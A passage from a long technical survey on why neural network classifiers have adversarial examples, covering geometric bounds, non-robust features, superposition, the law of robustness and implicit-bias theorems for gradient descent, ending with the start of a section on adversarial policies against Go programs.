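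The theorem assumes that a network makes some errors, so it doesn't explain why they occur. To explain them, Gilmer and colleagues used a simpler network that squares its hidden values. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients ended up in this range. With a million training points, most fell outside it, yet the estimated error rate was no more than about one in 10¹¹.

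The squared length of a random point on the inner sphere is spread almost evenly over the 500 axes, so the network in effect averages the coefficients. Coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, average to 0.8, which is acceptable. An attacker gets around the averaging by moving the point towards the axes with the largest coefficients.

The group then started training from a perfect solution. The average loss kept falling, but within 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. This is direct evidence for part of Yudkowsky's claim, since gradient descent moved from a flawless function to a flawed one. It did so because the loss rewards high average confidence and gives almost no weight to very rare errors.

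*Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point has a length of either 1 or 1.3. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a learner can also solve the problem robustly, using the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. If a program links every pair of points separated by at most a distance slightly greater than √2, the points on the inner sphere form one tightly connected group and those on the outer sphere have no links. A small change to a point doesn't alter this pattern, so a classifier built on it is nearly perfect even under attack.

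### Why real images may escape the theorem

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images, whose pixel values fill a cube with sides from 0 to 1. Take any classifier and a class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. For a random image from that class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or would do so after an ℓ2 change of at most ε, is at least

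1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class divided by the density of an even spread over the cube. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of size 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. That change is small, because opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart for a digit with 784 pixels.

Real images are far from evenly spread. If the images of one class used only half the range of each of the 784 pixels, the class would fill 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube's volume, and U would be about 10²³⁶. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 9.3, a third of the distance between opposite corners of the cube. A change that large could turn one digit into another.

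High dimension alone does not make images easy to attack. Shafahi's group enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of copies, which quadruples the number of dimensions. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, in proportion to the ℓ2 size of the image. Ordinarily trained networks did become easier to fool on larger digits, but the training must be at fault, because adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as the enlarged digits (3,072 against 3,136) but were much easier to attack. The group thinks this is because the photographs vary in more ways.

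Gilmer and colleagues found strong evidence that geometry doesn't force networks to be as fragile as they are. They constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary convolutional network got 0.7% of digits wrong, but the nearest error to a digit was on average only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network with about that error rate to have errors five times as far away.

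The theorems also apply to every other rule for classifying images, including a person's judgement. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) applies its bound to human vision. But a limit that also applies to people cannot explain why a network fails on a picture that people find easy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

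### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but fails that test.

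Suppose an image's brightness averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint texture averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.0125, and varies independently of brightness. The texture predicts the class better, because its class averages are eight standard deviations apart, while those for brightness are four apart.

The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 4 for brightness and 320 for texture. A typical image from the positive class scores 4 × 1 + 320 × 0.05 = 20. Lowering the texture by 0.1 reduces the score to −12, so the classifier gets the image wrong. The same change to brightness would lower the score by only 0.4. Training puts weight on small differences because they are informative, which the linear explanation could not account for.

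Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use such features by building training sets whose labels look wrong to people. They chose a new class for each image, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network put the image in that class, and gave the altered image the new label. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

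They picked each new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, for example that every cat becomes a dog. The table gives the percentage of unaltered test images that the new networks classified correctly. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
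| Altered images, random new classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, new classes by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The results for the fixed rule are lower but more striking, because a network that had learned from what people can see would have called cats dogs and scored almost zero. This network got 43.7% of the images right, so it must have learned from the small adversarial changes, and what it learned must also hold for normal photographs.

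The group also tried to remove the non-robust features. They altered an unrelated image until it produced the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as a given training image did. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the same training method can produce a robust or a fragile network, depending on the data.

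Transfer follows from this explanation because two networks that learn from separate samples of photographs can find the same fragile patterns, and a change that reverses a pattern then fools both. Ilyas's group trained five network designs on the set with the fixed rule. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

On this view gradient descent is "too smart" rather than "too dumb", as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts it. Non-robust features still fit Yudkowsky's description of squiggles, because they make the network behave in ways its makers did not intend. But any learner rewarded only for accuracy would tend to use them, so replacing gradient descent would not remove them.

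### Adversarial examples without useful features

In a reply to the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. Training on them did not produce a good classifier, so they contained no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples without those features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. These are closer to what Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind.

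In another reply, Gabriel Goh showed that some information from robust features leaks into the randomly relabelled set and accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the results for the fixed rule, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard for usefulness, that a feature should also help a network learn good general representations of images, and argues that non-robust features don't meet it. If so, that would limit how much we could learn from them about the world, but a classifier trained only for accuracy would still use them.

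### What robustness costs in accuracy and data

If fragile patterns help with prediction, giving them up can lower accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong input matches it 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other 10,000 inputs are weak, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak inputs has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

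An attacker allowed to shift every input by 0.06 can make the weak inputs look exactly like those of the other class. The rule that uses their mean is then right only 0.1% of the time, while a rule that uses only the strong input is still right 95% of the time.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both rules. After the attack, an example with the label +1 and a correct strong input looks exactly like an unattacked example with the label −1 and a wrong strong input, so a classifier that gets the attacked example right will get the unattacked one wrong. The first kind of example is 19 times as common as the second (95% against 5%), so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, however much training data it has.

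This conflict depends on the strong input being wrong 5% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. Photographs may be more like this problem. People supply the labels, so to the extent that human judgement is robust, there must be features that are both robust and almost always right. Adversarially trained networks would then lose accuracy on CIFAR-10 because they fail to find those features.

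Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can also require more data. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, in a pattern the learner doesn't know, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner can use a single example as its list of weights. The noise mostly cancels over so many coordinates, so the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate.

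But the individual weights are mostly noise. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.5 moves the score by about 20,000, twice the typical margin of 10,000. If the learner averages 100 examples, the noise in the weights falls from 5 to 0.5, and the same attack moves the score by only about 5,000. One example can be enough for ordinary accuracy in problems of this kind, but Schmidt's group proved that the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, whatever the learning method.

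This weakness comes from chance features of the sample. A second learner with a different example would have different noise in its weights, so an attack on the first learner's noise would not transfer. Limited data can therefore produce the kind of bug that Nakkiran described, alongside the shared weaknesses that come from real patterns.

### Features that share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how networks represent features internally, which neither geometry nor data explains. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained tiny networks to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then recover the list. Suppose the layer has one dimension and must store two features, each of which is usually zero. The network can store one as a positive number and the other as a negative number, and a ReLU on each output recovers whichever is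 active. This fails only when both are active, which happens 0.25% of the time if each is independently active 5% of the time.

Elhage's group found that networks often arranged features in opposite pairs like this. The networks also used triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes, depending on how rare the features were. These arrangements cause interference, because when the network reads one feature, it also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. On normal inputs few features are active, so the interference is small.

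An attacker can change many features at once, choosing the changes so that their effects on the reading of one feature add up. If 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, such an attack moves that reading √(100/20), or about 2.2, times as far as an equally large change to that feature alone. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that vulnerability more than tripled in the original experiment as superposition formed.

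Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied superposition by changing how rare the features were in the data. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from one dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, they made networks more robust with adversarial training, which reduced superposition. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

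Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet18, and not the reverse, because nobody had a way to set its level of superposition. They compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training, using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A PGD attack also increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

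The reconstruction result is the weaker evidence because adversarial training may make a network discard information, which would make its activity easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the study didn't test other explanations for this measure.

### Tests of superposition since 2025

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reported the strongest evidence against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. The paper estimated the number of features in a layer from how evenly the layer's activity is divided among them. Four equally active features count as four, but if one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

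Adversarial training up to doubled this number in tasks with two classes, but cut it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help defend them, and networks without it have to drop some.

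Their measure depends on how well the sparse autoencoder works, and they describe it as a proxy for complexity rather than a literal count. It also doesn't show whether the added features overlap in ways an attacker can use. Gorton and Lewis had already found that some robust toy networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

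Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied superposition directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). Their toy network passes the evidence for each class through a narrow layer, then has to name the class with the most evidence. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between the class directions and compared it with the changes that PGD found. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features no longer overlapped, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

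The toy network may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the features in the data were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The figure rose to 98% when the features tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, and the networks arranged them in nearly the same way. This fits the data explanation, because the data determine which weaknesses the networks share.

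The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson's group put a narrow layer just before the final class scores of a CIFAR-10 network. An attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects well, with an average correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so they must have relied mostly on something other than interference in that layer. The group concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but hasn't been shown to be necessary.

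In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for non-robust features. Under adversarial training, the network dropped all 70 weak features and no strong ones at each of the four levels of rarity tested. Under ordinary training, it dropped no features at the two highest levels of rarity.

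The set-up almost guaranteed this result. The attacker's budget was roughly 1, a tenth of the average size of an input, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attack could be several times larger than any weak feature, so keeping such a feature would have been of little use. The experiment shows that the two explanations are compatible, but not that real networks lose superposition for this reason.

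### More data, more capacity or a different objective

More ordinary data should help least if non-robust features are the main cause, because it would only give the network more evidence that the fragile patterns predict the label. If the geometric explanation is right, more data helps by reducing errors, but the distance to the nearest error grows very slowly unless the errors disappear completely, as they did for the network with squared units when its data were unlimited. Extra data should help most if the cause is accidents of a small sample, as in Schmidt's example, and it should help more once the training objective includes attacks.

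Superposition gives the best reason to expect that more capacity will make networks more robust, since features can overlap less when they have more dimensions to share. A larger network might instead use the extra dimensions to represent more features. The wider networks in Bereska's study did this, but they still became more robust under adversarial training.

The sphere experiments also suggest that Christiano guessed correctly that removing the last errors takes more capacity than reaching high accuracy. Gilmer's group trained a network in 2,000 dimensions with half the hidden units that a perfect solution requires. Its estimated error rates were only about one in 10²¹ on the inner sphere and one in a billion on the outer one. But if non-robust features are the cause of adversarial examples, a larger network trained in the ordinary way may find more of them.

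All three explanations give a reason to change the training objective. Ordinary training moved the sphere classifier away from a perfect solution, and its objective does not favour robust features over fragile ones that predict equally well. Adversarial training does favour robustness, but only to the input changes that its designers choose to include. The theorems on model size and implicit bias, from 2020 onward, address what gradient descent does when the objective does not favour robustness.

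For superposition, the corresponding change would be to penalise overlap between features directly. Gorton and Lewis expect this to have an unavoidable downside, because superposition lets a network do what would otherwise take a much larger one. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that reducing interference in language models let researchers change one feature with less effect on the others. It leaves open whether this would also make the models harder to attack.

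## 2020 onward: theorems on model size and gradient descent

No theorem shows that gradient descent always produces a function with inputs that a strong search can exploit. Researchers have proved that in some simple settings it learns a network about as robust as the data allow, while in others it learns a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the same data. The result depends on the data, the network's units and the loss, so Yudkowsky's "always" is too strong as a mathematical claim.

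### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that networks with such weights already have adversarial examples close to most inputs.

A random linear function shows why a small change to the input can reverse the sign of the output. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where each weight is Gaussian with variance 1/d and the input has length √d (for example, because every coordinate is 1 or −1). The output is then a random number of typical size 1. The weight vector has length close to 1, so moving the input a distance of 1 along it changes the output by about 1, which is enough to reverse the sign about 68% of the time. A photograph with 150,528 values has length 388 on this scale, so a change of length 1 is about a quarter of one per cent of its length. The linear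 explanation of 2014 relied on the same √d advantage.

Daniely and Schacham extended the argument to ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the output is usually small and that the slope stays above a fixed value everywhere near the input. An attacker who follows the gradient is therefore certain to change the output's sign within a distance of about 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) allowed almost any combination of layer widths. They proved that the gradient of such a network hardly changes over the distance an attack needs, so the network is nearly linear there. Very deep random networks have no adversarial examples because their output is nearly constant.

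These proofs covered networks in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, but many image classifiers use convolutions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) addressed convolutional networks by considering rotated versions of an input. A random network's output has the same probability distribution for every version, so the network typically gives a positive output to many versions and a negative output to many others. By concentration of measure, nearly every version then lies close to one whose output has the opposite sign, but the argument gives no way to find it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that a single gradient step is enough to change the output's sign with at least 95% probability, and that the step is about as short as possible. The proof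 requires smooth units, which excludes the ReLU.

Results about random weights don't establish what happens after training. A random network hasn't learned a task, so a change of sign isn't an error. Its output is also small relative to its slope, and training can change this ratio. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates, with one class centred where they are all 1 and the other where they are all −1. A linear classifier with every weight equal to 1/√d outputs √d at one centre and −√d at the other. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to move an input at either centre a distance of √d, all the way to the origin. This holds even though the classifier is linear and its weights are no larger than those of the random network.

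Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks with two to eight layers that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They scaled each image to length 28, so the theory for random weights predicts adversarial examples at a distance of about 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found one within a few units.

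### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that holds for any training method. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, and the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, it has memorised part of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant L, or steepest slope, must then be at least of order

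√(nd/p)

The exact bound also includes logarithmic factors and depends on how much noise the model has memorised. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n points, but with that few parameters L must be of order √d. Keeping L fixed as d grows takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips of +1 or −1 and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. It has four steps:

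1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. By concentration of measure, its values over almost the whole sphere lie within about L/√d of their average.
2. The function therefore can't equal +1 on a large part of the sphere and −1 on another large part. At least one of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
3. About half of the n labels have that value, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
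4. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is at most e^p × e^(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels and a model with a million parameters, the bound is √(60,000 × 784 / 1,000,000), or about 7, up to constants and logarithms. Lowering it to 1 would take about 47 million parameters. Images are scaled to a length of about 1, and the labels are +1 and −1. If the slope never exceeds 1, an attacker must move a correctly fitted image by at least 1 to bring its output to zero. With a slope of 7, a move of 0.15 could be enough.

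The pixel count probably overstates d, because images of digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. Bubeck and Sellke suggest an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The bound for a million parameters then falls to between about 1 and 3, and a smooth fit needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compared this estimate with the MNIST experiments of Mądry's group, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the networks trained for robustness on it at the time had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, since they had to guess both the effective dimension and the amount of noise.

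The law supports Christiano's guess that robustness requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy. But size is only a necessary condition, so a model with far more than nd parameters can still be extremely steep. Bubeck and Sellke describe one smooth function of about the minimum size, which puts a separate bump on each training point, but the law doesn't show that gradient descent will find a function like it. The steepest slope may also lie far from any real image, so a large L doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist close to the data.

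A developer can avoid the law by stopping training before the model memorises noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped adversarial training. Training a small network to copy a large one does not avoid the law, because the bound then depends on the size of the small network, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The factor of d in the law comes from the assumption that the data spread out in many directions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption and proves a bound of order √(n/p). For the million-parameter MNIST model this is 0.24, which rules out very little. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that applies to models of any size. This bound is only 1.01 for MNIST, but it becomes important when the number of examples is more than exponential in the dimension. The training points are then so close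 together that a model has to change steeply to fit different labels on neighbouring points.

None of these bounds directly concerns performance on new data under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called making that connection a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an attack of size ρ changes the output by at most Lρ. Suppose the typical error on the training points is 0.1, the noise in the labels is 0.2 and Lρ is 0.05. Under attack, the typical training error is at most 0.15, but the error on new data can't be below 0.2, because no model can predict the noise. A smooth model that has memorised noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. The paper derives lower bounds on L from this gap. The bound is again of order n^(1/d) over the whole class of smooth functions, but for functions with small training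 error it also depends on the size of the attack.

### Why gradient descent can pick a fragile network

Many settings of the weights usually fit the same data, and a training method's tendency to pick one kind is called its implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one fits the data equally well.

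They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss falls towards zero as the output times the label grows. Once the network gets every training point right, it can always lower the loss further by making its weights larger. The weights therefore grow forever, but their relative sizes settle down. Earlier theorems, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, describe where they settle, using this problem:

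minimise the sum of the squared weights, subject to output × label ≥ 1 for every training point

The relative sizes approach a solution that satisfies the problem's KKT conditions, which are the equivalent of a zero slope for a problem with constraints. This solution may not be the best one.

For a linear classifier, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the training points, so one might expect a robust result from a neural network too. An example from Vardi and colleagues shows why this can fail. Take 10,000 training points in 10,000 dimensions, where point i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first 5,000 have the label +1 and the rest −1. Two networks each have one hidden unit per training point, and each unit's output is added or subtracted according to that point's label:

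- In the robust network, unit i computes ReLU(0.02xᵢ − 1). On point i this gives 1, while every other unit is well below its threshold. An attacker would have to raise another coordinate to 50 before its unit had any effect, so no change shorter than 50 reverses the answer.
- In the fragile network, unit i computes ReLU(0.01xᵢ). This also gives 1 on point i, but every other unit is exactly at its threshold. An attacker can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative points, and each of their units then subtracts 0.0004. Together they subtract 2, so the output on a positive point goes from 1 to −1. The whole change has length 2.83.

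Both networks fit the data perfectly. The fragile network's sum of squared weights is about half as large, mainly because its units don't need the offset of −1. Making the weights small therefore removes the thresholds that protected the robust network.

The general theorem covers training points of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another. Its proof shows that every network satisfying the KKT conditions has the same weakness:

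1. The conditions make each hidden unit's incoming weights a combination of the training points. Units that raise the output have positive amounts of the positive points and negative amounts of the negative ones. Units that lower the output have the opposite signs.
2. Output times label is exactly 1 for every training point, so no point has any margin to spare.
3. The attacker multiplies each training point by its label, adds up the results, and moves a positive point in the opposite direction to this sum. Because the points are nearly at right angles, the move does not increase the input to any unit that raises the output.
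4. The same move increases the input to the units that lower the output. Some of these may be off at first, but none is far below its threshold, so a short move brings them all up to it.
5. Beyond that point their effects add up, and the output falls from 1 to −1 or below.

If the m training points are divided fairly evenly between the classes, the move has a length of order √(d/m). Moving a negative point in the opposite direction changes its classification too. One direction therefore works on every training point and on every network that gradient flow could end at, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This is a proven case of transfer between networks. Vardi and colleagues also constructed a network that fits the same points and withstands changes of order √d, a fixed fraction of each input's length.

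If the training points are random, the theorem allows at most about √d divided by a logarithm of them, or about ten for d = 10,000. In experiments with up to d^1.5 random points and d between 100 and 1,000, a change much shorter than √d along a single direction still reversed the answer on at least 92% of the training points. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile. To get close to the theoretical limit, the researchers kept raising the learning rate and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, long past the point where ordinary training stops.

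*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to unseen data and much larger training sets. The inputs come from k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, and all points in a cluster have the same label. Gradient flow leads to a network that classifies almost all new points correctly, but a single change of order √(d/k), applied to every point, reverses almost all of its answers. A different network, with one unit per cluster, is also accurate and withstands changes of up to √d/8. The theorem holds for any number of hidden units, so extra parameters don't remove the vulnerability here, even though the law of robustness requires them.

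Frei and colleagues point out that, for tight clusters, the simple method of giving each new point the label of its nearest training point is robust, because fooling it takes a change of order √d. The combination of gradient flow, ReLU units and the loss makes the network fragile in this case, since neither the data nor the number of dimensions forces it to be. This is some of the best theoretical evidence for Yudkowsky's view of gradient descent. The direction the attacker uses is also a non-robust feature.

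### Changing the units or the loss

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) kept the same kind of data and ordinary training but changed the network's units. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They expected a ReLU network to learn only the average direction of each class, so that it adds up the evidence for all 50 clusters in the class. At the centre of a positive cluster, that cluster contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing. An attacker can lower the evidence for each positive cluster by 0.01 and raise it for each negative cluster by 0.01. The total is then 0.5 for each class, so a change of length 0.1 moves the input to the decision boundary.

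If the network instead cubes the evidence for each cluster before adding it up, then after the same attack the original cluster still contributes 0.99³, or about 0.97, while the 50 negative clusters together contribute 50 × 0.01³, or 0.00005. Many small contributions no longer add up to much, so the attacker has to move about halfway to the centre of a negative cluster, a distance of 0.71, to change the answer.

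Min and Vidal's unit, the pReLU, raises the ReLU's output to a power p and divides by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. It therefore responds weakly to any input that is not closely aligned with its weights, which changes what gradient flow learns. When the initial weights are very small, the units first turn towards particular directions and only later grow. Ordinary ReLUs (p = 1) tend to turn towards the average of a class, while pReLUs with p = 3 tend to turn towards individual clusters.

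In 2024 Min and Vidal proved how robust the two resulting classifiers are. They proved only part of the turning process, and only for a simplified training set containing just the cluster centres. They conjectured that full training reaches these classifiers, and simulations with ten clusters supported this. They later proved that gradient flow with pReLU units learns a robust classifier for certain Gaussian mixtures (described in Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*). Because the training used no attacks, this result is a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent must produce a fragile function.

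The pReLU suits data made of separate clusters, which real images may not form. But when Min and Vidal trained pReLU networks to tell even digits from odd ones, the networks became more robust as p increased. Those with p above 1 were also slightly more accurate than the ReLU network on unaltered images.

Changing the loss is the more common remedy. At ICLR 2025, Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li presented a proof that adversarial training strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones. The proof covers a two-layer convolutional network and data that contain both kinds of feature. In the earlier example of brightness and texture, an attack that shifts the faint texture by 0.1 swaps the texture's average values in the two classes, so texture points to the wrong class in the attacked images. Each training step then reduces the weight on texture but not the weight on brightness, which still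 points to the right class.

For a simpler model, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that training approaches the best possible robust classifier as the amount of data grows. The model reads labelled examples from a new task and produces a linear classifier θ for that task. An attacker who can move an input by a distance r lowers the score of a linear classifier by at most r‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of its weight vector. Training can use this exact worst case instead of approximating it with an attack such as PGD. The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained, which makes the loss convex, so gradient flow cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

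### How long gradient descent takes

Gradient flow is a mathematical idealisation, and its guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited time. Smorodinsky and colleagues measured how long ordinary gradient descent needs in about the smallest possible case, a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust network puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the points. Gradient descent approaches this boundary once it classifies both points correctly, but the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

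After an early phase, each unit responds to just one of the points. The boundary is then at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ are their offsets. The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting values and is almost never zero. The boundary therefore reaches 0 only because the denominator grows. With the exponential loss, the gradient shrinks as the network's outputs grow, so the weights grow only as fast as ln t.

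If the boundary's distance from the middle after t steps is 1/ln t, it is 0.14 after 1,000 steps and 0.07 after a million. Halving the distance again would take a trillion steps, because each halving requires squaring the number of steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow and think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because they may contain small parts that behave the same way. That is plausible, but they have proved the slow rate only for the two-unit case. In the numerical example it does little harm, since a boundary 0.07 from the middle still leaves 93% of the best possible margin. It would matter more if the starting values were badly unbalanced. Slow convergence also weakens the negative results, since ordinary training may stop far from the fragile limit that Vardi and colleagues analysed.

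None of the proofs about training covers a deep network with non-linear units trained on photographs. They also assume an attacker who makes a small change to a normal input, so they don't address a planner that searches all possible inputs for the highest score. The table lists the main assumptions and conclusions.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, 2020 to 2026 | Untrained networks of fixed depth | A small change reverses the sign of the output for most inputs |
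| Law of robustness, 2021 | Any training method; the model memorises noise; data spread in many directions | A smooth fit needs about nd parameters |
| Margin maximisation, 2022 | Two-layer ReLU network; gradient flow; few training points, nearly at right angles | One small change reverses the answer on every training point, though a robust network exists |
| Clustered data, 2023 | Two-layer ReLU network; gradient flow; many clusters, nearly at right angles | The network is accurate on new data but fragile, though a robust network exists |
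| pReLU units, 2024 and later | Two-layer pReLU network; gradient flow; certain Gaussian mixtures | Training without attacks gives a robust classifier |
| Adversarial training, 2025 | Two-layer convolutional network; data with robust and non-robust features | Training strengthens robust features and suppresses the others |
| Linear transformer, 2026 | Only the last layer trained, on an exact worst-case loss; Gaussian mixtures | Training approaches the best robust classifier as data grow |
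| Convergence speed, 2026 | Two ReLU units; two training points; gradient descent | The boundary approaches the most robust position, with an error of order 1/ln t |

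## 2022 onward: opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

None of the theorems covers a large network trained for years against an opponent. Programs that play the board game Go allow a test of this case, because the best of them learned by playing against themselves and play far better than any person. They also need not give up ordinary skill to become robust, since perfect play is safe against every opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a player that loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, in more than 97% of games.

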